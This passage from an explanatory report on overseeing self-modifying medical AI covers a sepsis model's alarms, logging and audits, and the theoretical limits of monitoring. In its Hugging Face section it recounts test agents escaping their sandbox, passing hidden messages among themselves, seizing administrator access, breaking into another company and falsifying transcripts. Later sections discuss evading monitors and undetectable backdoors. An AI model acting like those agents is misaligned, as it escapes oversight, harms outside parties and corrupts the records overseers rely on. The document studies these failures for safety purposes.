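The sepsis lead, a senior clinician, is in charge of the response and is on call at all hours, with a named deputy. The lead can freeze learning, restore an earlier version or switch to the checklist without asking permission.

As a fallback, nurses complete the vital-signs checklist every four hours and call a doctor when the score passes a fixed limit. Each ward practises this four times a year.

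| Alarm | Immediate response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The daily share of patients flagged is a third above or below normal for three days | Engineers warn the lead and hold the next update | Staff check the data feeds and review 50 charts within a week |
| The cumulative sum for missed cases passes 4 | The lead freezes learning | Within two working days, engineers run the current and previous versions on the same old and new patients. The lead restores the previous version if it does better on the new ones |
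| A group with at least 100 cases is more than 10 points behind the rest, or its sensitivity is below 80% | Nurses use the checklist for that group as well as the model, and the lead freezes learning | Engineers look for an earlier version without the problem |
| The software withholds one treatment without a clinician's confirmation | The software restores the order and pages the patient's clinician. The lead turns off automatic withholding in every hospital | Sepsis flags continue while engineers find the cause |
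| The model gives no scores for 30 minutes, or neither the current nor the previous version finds 70% of recent confirmed cases | All wards switch to the checklist | The model stays off until it meets the conditions for restart |

**Patients already affected.** Whenever the lead restores a version or switches to the checklist, staff reassess every patient on the wards the same day, starting with those the model most recently scored as low-risk.

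**Conditions for restart.** The hospitals' sepsis committee, which does not include the engineers who retrain the model, approves a restart when all of these hold:

- Engineers have identified the cause in writing and corrected it. If the training score was wrong, they have changed the score and not just retrained the model.
- The version passes its admission test, including every ethical case and a comparison with the original model.
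- The version has scored patients in the background, without clinicians seeing the results, until it has covered 200 confirmed sepsis cases. That takes about two weeks, plus the time for chart reviews.
- It flagged at least 170 of the 200 and no more than 18 of every 100 patients without sepsis. A version with a true sensitivity of 88% would reach 170 about nine times in ten, and one with 80% about one time in twenty.

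After a restart, the cumulative sum goes back to zero, but its baseline stays at 12%. Monthly retraining stays frozen until the restarted version has been in use for a month without another alarm.

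## Records, audits and reports after operation

Chart reviews take weeks and the sepsis model retrains every month, so by the time the model's alarm sounds, a newer version may have replaced the one that caused the problem. Staff can find out what happened only if the hospitals have kept the old version and a record of what it did.

### What to keep

For a locked model, one copy of the model and a log of its outputs may be enough. For a self-modifying system, the hospitals also need a history of its changes:

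- **Versions.** They keep every version of the weights, alert thresholds, instructions, notes and tools. If an agent runs on another company's language model, they record which version of that model it used.
- **Data.** They keep the data behind each change, with the labels as they stood at the time. Staff enter later corrections separately, because overwriting a label would hide what the model had learned from.
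- **Approvals.** They record the test results, the versions compared, the rule applied, the decision and any exception.
- **Actions.** They record what the system received, what it did and how staff responded.

Exceptions are easy to leave out of records. For each round of retraining, AEGIS records the path a candidate took through the decision rules. In round 8 of the sepsis experiment by Afdideh and colleagues, an exception waived a check and let a version through. The recorded path marks that check as passed and does not mention the exception, so a later reviewer could not tell that the check had been waived.

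The log should record each time an agent writes, loads or deletes a note. If the hospitals copied the follow-up agent's notes only at the end of each month, they would miss a note that the agent wrote on Monday and deleted on Thursday. The agent must be unable to edit the log.

### A log entry for the sepsis model

The hospitals make one entry for each version and one for each score. This is the entry for version 15, whose training data turn out to be faulty:

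| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 15, in use from 1 June at 06:00, replacing version 14 |
| Files | Weights, settings and alert threshold (0.35), each with a digital fingerprint |
| Training data | A copy of the records and labels as they stood on 25 May |
| Training method | Code version, training score and random seed |
| Admission test | Sensitivity 88.2%, specificity 85.1%, compared with version 14 and the original |
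| Decision | The gate accepted the version, with no exceptions |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. The next entry is for a patient whom version 15 failed to flag:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and patient | 9 June at 14:10, patient code 48213 |
| Version | 15 |
| Inputs | Every value with its time of measurement, such as lactate of 2.9 mmol/L from 11:40 |
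| Output | Risk of 0.31, so no flag |
| Staff response | A doctor ordered antibiotics at 22:05 |
| Added on 4 July | Chart review confirmed sepsis, probably from about 13:00 |

The time of each measurement matters because a model's output can depend on the age of a test as well as its result. For example, the intensive care model in Bern predicted lower risks as laboratory tests got older, and a log of values alone would not have shown this.

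### Working back from the alarm

Suppose the cumulative-sum alarm sounds on 31 August, when staff finish reviewing July's charts. The model missed 17% of sepsis cases in both June and July, up from 12%. Version 15 ran in June, version 16 in July and version 17 in August.

1. **Fix the time of onset.** The cumulative sum was last at zero at the end of May, so the rise probably began in June. The data can't identify the day. A week brings about 93 sepsis cases, of which the model would now miss 16 instead of 11, and a difference that small could be chance. If a laboratory changed its instruments on 8 June, the timing alone wouldn't show whether the instruments or version 15 caused the problem.

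2. **Find the responsible version.** Engineers run all the recent versions on the same patients, using outcomes from reviewed charts. Versions 13 and 14 flag 88% of the sepsis cases, and versions 15 to 17 flag 83%. The problem therefore began with version 15. The response plan compares the current version only with the one before it, and here version 16 is as bad as version 17. The hospitals need to keep more than one old version. In a slow decline, no single version stands out, so engineers have to compare each with the original.

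3. **Replay the case.** Engineers run version 15 on the logged inputs for patient 48213 and should get the same risk, 0.31. If they don't, the log has left out something that affected the score, and they have to find it before they can trust other replays. Version 14 gives the same patient a risk of 0.52 and would have flagged them. For an agent, they would need several replays.

4. **Separate the three causes.** Version 14 does as well on June's and July's patients as on earlier ones, which makes the new instruments an unlikely cause. Version 15 does worse on both. That leaves a bad update or a wrong training score. Engineers repeat the training of version 15 with corrected labels. If sensitivity returns to 88%, the old labels caused the drop. If it stays at 83%, the training score is the more likely cause. In this example it returns to 88%, because a newly acquired hospital had sent its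 records before staff finished entering sepsis diagnoses.

5. **Count those affected.** From June to August the hospitals had 1,200 sepsis cases and the model missed 204, which is 60 more than expected at the old rate. More than 60 patients may have been affected, though. Suppose version 14 would have flagged 90 of the 204 but missed 30 whom the newer versions flagged. The net difference is 60, but staff need to look up all 90. Their charts will show who received treatment late, since a nurse may have noticed some of them without a flag.

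6. **Correct the system and the monitor.** The hospitals restore version 14 and retrain only on reviewed records. They also ask why the admission test passed version 15. Its test cases took their labels from the same unfinished records, so it counted many misses as correct. From now on, test cases come only from reviewed charts. Reviewing charts in two weeks instead of four would also have brought the alarm forward by two weeks and spared about ten patients a missed flag.

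### Why incident databases miss gradual decline

US rules on medical devices require manufacturers and hospitals to file reports after certain events. Under Part 803 of the federal device regulations, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. Under Part 806, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to report the correction. Restoring an earlier version of a model could count as such a correction.

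A gradual decline may never produce an event that anyone recognises. The sepsis model loses half a percentage point of sensitivity a month, and after a year it misses 72 cases a month instead of 48. Each of the 72 looks like the misses the model has always made, so nobody can say which 24 the decline caused. According to Afdideh and colleagues, gradual degradation is not a reportable event in the United States, so the FDA's database cannot capture it.

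A review by Babic and colleagues found 943 adverse-event reports for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. That is little more than one report per device in up to 14 years. The low number could mean that the devices are safe or that few people report problems. The reports don't include how many patients each device assessed or how often it was wrong, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

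### What algorithmovigilance would add

Drug regulators face a similar problem. If a drug raises the rate of heart attacks from 2% to 3%, no doctor can tell which of the heart attacks it caused, but comparing thousands of patients can reveal the increase. Pharmacovigilance, the surveillance of drugs after approval, therefore uses studies of rates as well as reports of single cases. Algorithmovigilance is the proposal to monitor health care algorithms in the same way.

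For the sepsis model, this would mean reporting the missed-case rate regularly, even when nothing seems wrong. Each report would include the number of patients, the model version and the results for each patient group. Other hospitals could then add their results. If ten hospital groups of the same size pooled their cases, chance would typically move the monthly rate by about half a percentage point instead of 1.6, and a two-point fall in sensitivity would usually be clear within a month.

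The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug is essentially the same in every hospital. If ten hospital groups each retrain the sepsis model on their own patients, they have ten different models after a month. A pooled average could look stable while one of them declined badly. Pooling is still useful for judging the retraining procedure, which all ten share, but each group would also have to monitor its own model.

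### Logging and monitoring duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act goes further than event reports by requiring high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the organisation that uses the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include prioritising emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Both dates reflect the 2026 postponement.

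The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. For medical AI, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* interprets it as covering model versions, inputs, outputs, times, clinicians' overrides and adverse events. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* adds identifiers for the datasets and for each training run, which engineers would need to repeat the training of version 15. Nannini and colleagues report that the European standards meant to settle such details were still drafts in early 2026. Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short to reconstruct a decline that takes a year.

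Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale under a written plan. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as how the sepsis model interacts with the follow-up agent. The original *Article 72* required the Commission to set a template for the plan by 2 February 2026. After the amendment, the Commission is due to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026).

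It is less clear when Article 72 begins to apply to medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, gives 2 August 2026. If that is right, manufacturers have to start monitoring their devices under Article 72 two years before the Act requires the devices to keep logs. Either way, the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires surveillance after sale.

### The Hugging Face incident: who detected what

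The investigations of a July 2026 incident are a good test of how much logs can establish. During a cybersecurity test at the AI company OpenAI, agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software service. Later agents acted on these messages, which makes the messages part of the system's memory for anyone reconstructing what the agents did.

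OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date | Who noticed, and what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual network activity, which staff traced to a test | Staff decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
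| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own monitoring | It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity in the company's own systems | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them | The companies linked their investigations |

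Neither company could identify the full incident from its own logs. Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was behind it, and OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until nine days after the break-in began. Details that appeared in both sets of records provided the link. Hospitals and their suppliers can make such matches easier by using the same version numbers and patient codes.

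The monitors had also raised true alarms before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One internal team saw agents using the message board in late May, but in early July the people in charge of incident response still didn't know how important this was.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate in hindsight and gave no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert would have achieved little if staff had again let the test continue. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false.

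### What the logs established

Hugging Face used language-model agents to reconstruct the attack's timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events and to separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. The hospitals should decide before an incident which tools may read their logs, which contain patient data.

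METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) separately examined why the agents acted as they did. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The report draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers.

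The investigators also checked whether their records were complete. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. At their request, it later provided a broader set covering agents that had used the message board. They chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The hospitals could do the same by choosing 100 pages that clinicians received and looking for each in the follow-up agent's log.

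### What remained uncertain

The transcripts didn't record times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Agents had deliberately put false entries in over 7% of the transcripts. The false entries METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR considers it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way but can't rule it out. Continuously copying the messages to a separate system would have removed much of that doubt.

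There was also too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not catch the model lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. A different model would at least have been less likely to reason like the attackers.

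METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The causes are the least certain part. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also says the research model behind most of the attack had been trained while agents already had an unintended message board and internet access. Training may therefore have taught the model to look for both, but METR did not investigate training, so it couldn't test this.

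According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of those data to see whether its behaviour changed, much as the hospitals' engineers retrained version 15 with corrected labels.

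## What no monitor can know about a self-modifying system

METR's investigators lacked some records of the Hugging Face incident, and better logging would have supplied most of them. But a monitor couldn't know some things about a system even with complete logs, the system's full code and unlimited time. Most of these concern what the system will do in future, but a monitor can often notice a breach that nobody could have predicted.

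### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. For each such property, no checker can give the right answer for every possible program. For example, no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it will ever withhold antibiotics from a hospital patient without a clinician's confirmation.

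A checker can easily tell whether a program has more than 1,000 lines, because that is a property of how the program is written. But the hospitals' limits are about how the program behaves.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, sketch a proof in which a program turns the checker against itself. For the rule on antibiotics, it works like this:

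1. The program contains a copy of the checker and can read its own code.
2. It runs the checker on that code.
3. If the checker answers "safe", the program withholds a treatment without confirmation.
4. If the checker answers "unsafe", the program never withholds anything.

The checker is wrong in both cases, and it also fails if it never answers. A programmer could do this to any proposed checker, so no checker can be right about every program.

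*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents the same difficulty as a moral choice. An engineer suspected of sabotage delivers the software for a railway switch, along with its complete code. A robot guard must release her if the software can never send a train towards workers on the track, and detain her otherwise. One choice is clearly right, but no algorithm can make the right choice for all the software she might deliver. Running the software would eventually reveal a fault that occurs on the inputs the robot tried, but it could never show that no fault will occur. The paper also mentions real viruses that act only on certain dates, which a test on any other day would miss.

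A computer with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so in theory a checker could get around this limit by going through all of them. But a computer with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, as Melo and colleagues point out, which is too many for anyone to check.

Self-modification also raises the question of whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows that Rice's theorem also applies to this question, so no algorithm can answer it for every system, even if it starts with a correct certificate for the current version.

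Fox (2024), however, uses a different formal model in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* and finds that Rice's theorem does not in general determine whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. He concludes that deciding such traits may be possible.

### Can an observer tell that a robot will always obey?

Robots differ from the programs in Rice's theorem because they keep interacting with their surroundings and must respond to each situation in a limited time. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) therefore prove separate results for robots in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. Their robots run a fixed program that repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. An observer can read the program and watch the robot, and wants to know whether the robot will always obey a given set of rules. The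 model leaves out learning, but the results also apply to robots that can learn, since such a robot might never learn anything.

One result is that, if robots can use unlimited memory, no algorithm can determine for every robot whether it will always obey a given non-trivial rule. A rule is non-trivial here if some robot always obeys it but would sometimes break it if someone changed only its actions and left its sensing and reasoning alone. In the proof, such a robot also runs an unrelated calculation in the background, 100 steps per cycle. If the calculation ever finishes, the robot switches to the changed actions. To know whether the robot will always obey, an observer must therefore know whether the calculation will ever finish. This is Alan Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every calculation.

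The other result assumes that the robots have limited memory and concerns how one robot influences another. A robot "targets" another when it sends a message meant to influence it, for example by telling it to turn left. The observer has a module that receives both robots' programs, the targeted robot's state and the situation that robot faces. The module must output yes or no to whether the message will obey the rule. It may work in any way, even one that no computer could carry out, provided it always gives the same output for the same inputs and is fast and small enough for a robot to use.

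This result uses an agreed list of exceptional situations, such as those that arise in an operating theatre. Here, a rule is non-trivial if, in at least one of those situations, one possible message obeys it and another breaks it, whichever robots are involved.

van Leeuwen and Wiedermann defeat the module with a robot that consults it. When this robot targets another of its own kind in such a situation, it asks the module what a robot like itself will do. If the module predicts an obedient message, the robot sends the one that breaks the rule. If the module predicts a breach, the robot sends the obedient message. With unlimited memory, the same argument rules out every module of this type, however large or slow.

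The proof depends on conditions that a hospital can partly avoid. It assumes that the module never answers "I don't know", whereas a practical monitor can refer a doubtful case to a person. It also assumes that the robot can use the module or a copy of it. If the hospitals keep their monitor out of the follow-up agent's reach, the agent is less likely to become a program that defeats the monitor, though such a program still exists in theory. The agent might still learn to anticipate alarms if it sees which of its actions set them off.

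More importantly, the module has to work out from the programs what the message will be, before seeing it. A monitor placed between the two robots could read the message instead. This is enough for a rule against sending patient data to unauthorised people, provided the monitor knows who is authorised. It would not help with rules where a breach depends on distant consequences.

A second paper by Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (2022), uses a simpler model and the plain meaning of "non-trivial", that some robots have the property and some don't. A verifier may read the robot's program and test the robot in situations the verifier chooses, but it must eventually stop and give a verdict. The robot behaves well until the verdict. It then starts breaking the rule if the verdict is "obeys", and goes on behaving well if the verdict is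 "does not obey".

They conclude from this that "ethical governors", components meant to keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs, cannot exist, but that conclusion is too strong. The proof rules out a verifier that halts and judges all future behaviour at once. A governor that checks each proposed action doesn't have to make that judgement, and could block the robot's first bad action if it can recognise that the action is bad. The proof is a good argument against relying on approval tests alone.

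### Yampolskiy's case against monitoring

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, cites the robot results and argues more broadly that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI. He defines monitoring as observing and understanding a system well enough to predict its advanced capabilities and unsafe effects, so that people can intervene before they occur. The hospitals' missed-case alarm wouldn't meet this definition, because it sounds only after the model has begun to miss more patients. A monitor that compares a trace with written conditions has an easier task, and many of his arguments don't apply to it.

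| Yampolskiy's argument | Can anyone predict the behaviour? | Can a monitor notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| New abilities can appear without warning, and nobody tests for abilities they haven't thought of | Often not | Yes, if a written condition covers the resulting action |
| For some systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step | Not without running them | Yes, because the monitor watches the run |
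| A system may cooperate until it is powerful enough to turn on its operators | Not from its past conduct | Yes, but perhaps too late to stop it |
| A system that knows it is under observation may behave differently | Not reliably from tests | Yes, unless it can hide its actions |
| AI acts faster than people can react | Not in the time available | Not if people do the watching, though software may be fast enough |
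| A system may do part of its reasoning in outside databases or other AI systems | Not from the system alone | Only if the trace includes what happens there |
| Whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it | Not even with full access to the code | Only if someone later finds that an output was wrong |

The last three arguments also apply to ordinary monitoring. Yampolskiy's example of excessive speed is a flash crash in a financial market, in which the damage is complete before anyone can respond. Speed matters less for the sepsis model, where a clinician has time to question a missing flag, than for software that can cancel drug orders at every hospital in the group within a second.

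When reasoning spreads outside a system, as it did through the agents' message board in the Hugging Face attack, a trace of any single agent omits much of what led to its actions. Extending the trace to every service an agent can write to would help, but there would be more to monitor.

A backdoor is a secret way to make a model give a chosen answer. Yampolskiy describes work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest trainer can build a backdoor that reverses the model's classification of any input after a slight change to that input. Without the secret key, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Someone with the key could slightly change a patient's recorded values so that the model no longer flags sepsis. A later chart review would find a missed case that looked like any other. The hospitals would be more likely to notice the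 altered record if they compared it with the laboratory's original.

Some of Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. He compares monitoring to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that people must stop a system from learning to assess its state. This is an analogy, not a proof, and the sepsis model does not change between monthly updates. He also points out that nobody can observe whether an AI system has conscious experiences. This matters for the system's welfare, but a monitor can check whether a clinician confirmed a decision without that information.

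Yampolskiy calls continuous monitoring after release crucial and recommends keeping a full log of a system's reasoning and actions. His argument is strong against a developer who promises to know all of a model's abilities before release, but it does not show that the hospitals can't detect an unconfirmed withholding.

### Replies to the impossibility results

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but people can still prove properties of a program they build to be checkable. Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network needs a fixed amount of computation, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes.

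Proving that the answers are good is much harder. Engineers could in principle test a finished network on every possible input. Even if the sepsis model had only 20 inputs with ten possible levels each, testing all 10²⁰ combinations at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years. Each monthly update would require a new test. Even with a complete list of the model's answers, the hospitals would not know from it which patients had sepsis.

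Another reply is to limit what a system may change. If retraining can alter only the sepsis model's weights, every later version will still only turn a patient's data into a score. The hospitals can then be sure, without examining any version, that no update will let the model cancel orders, but they can't be sure that its scores will remain accurate.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a certificate of safety. This is true of systems that are free to change in any way, but a system whose changes are limited, like the sepsis model's, can keep its certificate while it changes. He accepts that restrictions can provide safety, but objects that they make a system less general. That loss is greater for the follow-up agent, which may write and run its own code and so can change in almost any way. Limits strict enough to support a proof might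 prevent it from doing its job.

A monitor can also block a bad action without predicting it. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that, like a shield, replaces each model output it rejects with one known to be acceptable. The filter works for any model that is guaranteed to produce an answer, regardless of the model's internals, so it keeps working when the weights change.

The filter needs a correct test for bad outputs and an acceptable output to replace them with. It has both for the limit on withheld treatment but neither for sepsis flags. The filter could reject wrong scores only if it could identify which patients have sepsis, and then the hospitals wouldn't need the model. Replacing the model's output with a flag for every patient would prevent missed cases but make the flags useless.

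A filter on single outputs also doesn't guarantee the result of a long series of outputs. Melo and colleagues note that a language model that always finishes its answer can become part of an agent that never finishes its task, because the agent keeps calling the model. A fixed limit on the number of steps solves that problem, but it doesn't stop an agent from reaching a harmful result through steps that each pass the filter.

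Finally, machines can monitor machines, which removes the problem of slow human reactions. One option Yampolskiy lists is to run two copies of a system on the same task, with the goal worded slightly differently, and stop both if they reach very different conclusions. This could reveal an unstable decision but would miss an error that both copies share. Monitors can share errors too. If three monitors each miss 10% of breaches independently, only one breach in 1,000 will get past all three. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least one breach in 20 will get past all three.

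### How much a clean record proves

The hospitals could also accept that they can't prove anything about the system and estimate how often it breaches a limit. If it completes n independent runs without a breach, the highest breach rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the hospitals can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be zero, but the runs can't show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the hospitals would need about three million clean runs.

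These numbers are hard to reach. If the software withholds treatment 40 times a month, it will take more than six years to make 3,000 such decisions, and the model will have retrained 75 times by then. The hospitals would have to rely mainly on simulated cases, which are good evidence only if they resemble real ones.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose engineers run 30 test cases 100 times each, and the software always responds the same way to a given case. Their 3,000 clean results then count as only 30 pieces of evidence, so the breach rate could still be almost 10%.

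The 3,000 runs are evidence only about the version that produced them, so they may no longer apply once the system changes itself. If twelve monthly versions each completed 250 runs without a breach, the hospitals could put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the average breach rate of the twelve, but the limit for any one version would be about 1.2%. They would have no limit for the thirteenth version until they tested it.

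Evidence gathered before a change is still valid if the change can't affect the behaviour in question. If retraining doesn't change the drug-order software or its inputs, earlier clean runs of that software still count. But if the software's decisions depend on the model's scores, a retrained model can produce combinations that the earlier runs never included. Engineers therefore need to know what a change can affect before they decide which tests to repeat.

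Gumbau Mezquita proves a related limit on practical schemes that examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour and don't reject correct evidence. For each such scheme, some series of changes would pass at every stage even though the system violated the condition throughout. The proof doesn't show that such a series is likely. The danger is greater when the system can choose its changes after seeing the tests, which is another reason to keep test cases hidden and replace some of them regularly.

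### Why a system can't vouch for its successor

A system that approves its own changes by proof faces a different difficulty, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle. It comes from Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states for logical systems at least as strong as standard arithmetic. If such a logical system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

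Suppose a system acts only after proving that an action is safe, and it wants to hand over to a successor that reasons from the same axioms:

1. The system can't check all the successor's future actions in advance. It needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
2. Because both use the same axioms, this would also be a guarantee of the system's own proofs.
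3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the guarantee for a particular action only if it can already prove that this action is safe.
4. If it could prove the guarantee for all actions, it could therefore prove every action safe, including harmful ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

The system could instead choose a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, which it may be able to prove sound. But if every generation did this, their reasoning would keep getting weaker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two earlier constructions that avoid this. Each produces an endless series of agents that can all justify activating the next one and never fall below a chosen level of reasoning power.

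The same paper also suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, so that the new code can reason but not act. This is easier to implement, since the old code still controls what the machine does. Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning, and offers two that remain consistent.

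The obstacle matters for designs such as the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. It doesn't stop the hospitals from approving a retrained sepsis model, because they check the model from outside, using test results rather than the model's own proof that it is safe. Those results provide only statistical evidence, with the limits described above.

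### When the monitor itself learns

A fixed monitor becomes less useful as the system and its surroundings change, but Yampolskiy sees a paradox in letting the monitor learn too. The more capable monitor that people build to understand a more capable system may itself become hard to understand or control. It might also influence the system it watches, or the two might keep making each other more complex.

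Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding supervisors can't solve the problem, because anything able to audit a fully general AI would itself have to be fully general, so it would need a supervisor too, and so on without end. This argument holds for a supervisor that must judge everything a system could do, but not for a monitor with a narrow task. The program that looks for a clinician's confirmation, for example, can be short enough for people to read and test, however complicated the system it monitors.

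A more immediate problem is that a learning monitor's own misses can corrupt its training data. Suppose a monitor looks for harmful delays by the follow-up agent, and staff investigate only its alarms. In one month there are 100 such delays, and the monitor flags 90. The ten it misses all involve patients who had just moved between wards. Staff confirm the 90, and the other ten enter the records as normal behaviour. When the monitor retrains on these records, it learns that delays after a transfer are normal. Its false alarms may fall at the same time, so it could appear to be improving.

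The hospitals should therefore treat a learning monitor as another self-modifying system and test each change to it before use. Its protected cases should cover every kind of known breach, including some that earlier versions missed. Staff can also stage breaches in a test copy of the hospital's software, without labeling them for the monitor. If the monitor used to catch 48 of 50 staged breaches and now catches 40, it has probably become worse, even if the number of real alarms looks normal.

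It is also best not to update the monitor and the system at the same time. Suppose alarms fall from 40 a month to 10 after both change. The agent may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more problems. As with versions of the sepsis model, engineers can tell which by running the old and new monitors on the same traces. If the old monitor still raises about 40 alarms on a month of new traces, the agent's behavior probably hasn't improved.

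For hard limits, the hospitals can keep a locked check for unconfirmed withholdings and use the learning monitor only to look for problems that nobody has written a rule for. The learning monitor could add alarms but never cancel one from the locked check. After a bad update, the learning monitor could cause needless work or miss an unfamiliar problem, but it couldn't silence an alarm about a written limit.

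## Consent and research ethics when a medical system keeps learning

Test results for one version of a self-modifying system may not hold for the next. Regulators therefore can't be sure what they are approving, and clinicians can't be sure what they are asking patients to accept. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes the regulators' side of this, which bioethicists call the update problem. A regulator that judges a medical model safe and effective can authorise only that version, which gives up later improvements, or also allow the model to go on learning, which exposes patients to faults that arise after approval.

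Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) give examples of such faults in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*. One model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk of dying, a pattern that was real in the data but dangerously misleading. A model that learns in use could learn a similar error after approval. It could also suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what it learned earlier. If someone tampers with its training data, the damage can affect every later patient.

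Medical systems that keep learning are not yet in wide use, as Aquino, Rogers and colleagues (2024) note in *Defining change*, so the debate about consent mostly concerns future systems.

### The argument that continued learning is research

Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, argue that regulators have to settle an earlier question. If a system learns from the patients it helps to treat, are those patients research subjects? The answer matters because a doctor is supposed to act for the patient's benefit, while a researcher may act for the sake of knowledge. The Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics from 1978, defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge. The argument goes as follows:

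1. Training a medical model on patients' data before release is research.
2. Learning after release is essentially the same process with new patients' data.
3. This learning fits the Belmont definition. It tests and revises a model of the world, and the result can be applied to other people, even if nobody can read it off the weights.
4. The patient who supplies the data usually gains nothing from the learning, because a model that didn't learn from them would have served them equally well.
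5. The learning brings the patient into a relationship with people who want their data. A manufacturer has a reason to encourage use of the system where a patient doesn't need it, especially if the patient has a rare condition. It may also have a reason to exclude patients who would benefit.
6. The learning can harm or burden patients. The model may learn something false, clinicians' understanding of it may go out of date, and staff may order extra tests just to supply data.
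7. Continued learning is therefore research unless someone can show otherwise, and the patients are research subjects.

Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for a device that learns from one patient only to help that patient, such as an implant that adjusts to its wearer's epileptic seizures. The exception does not apply if the manufacturer also uses what the device has learned to improve other people's implants.

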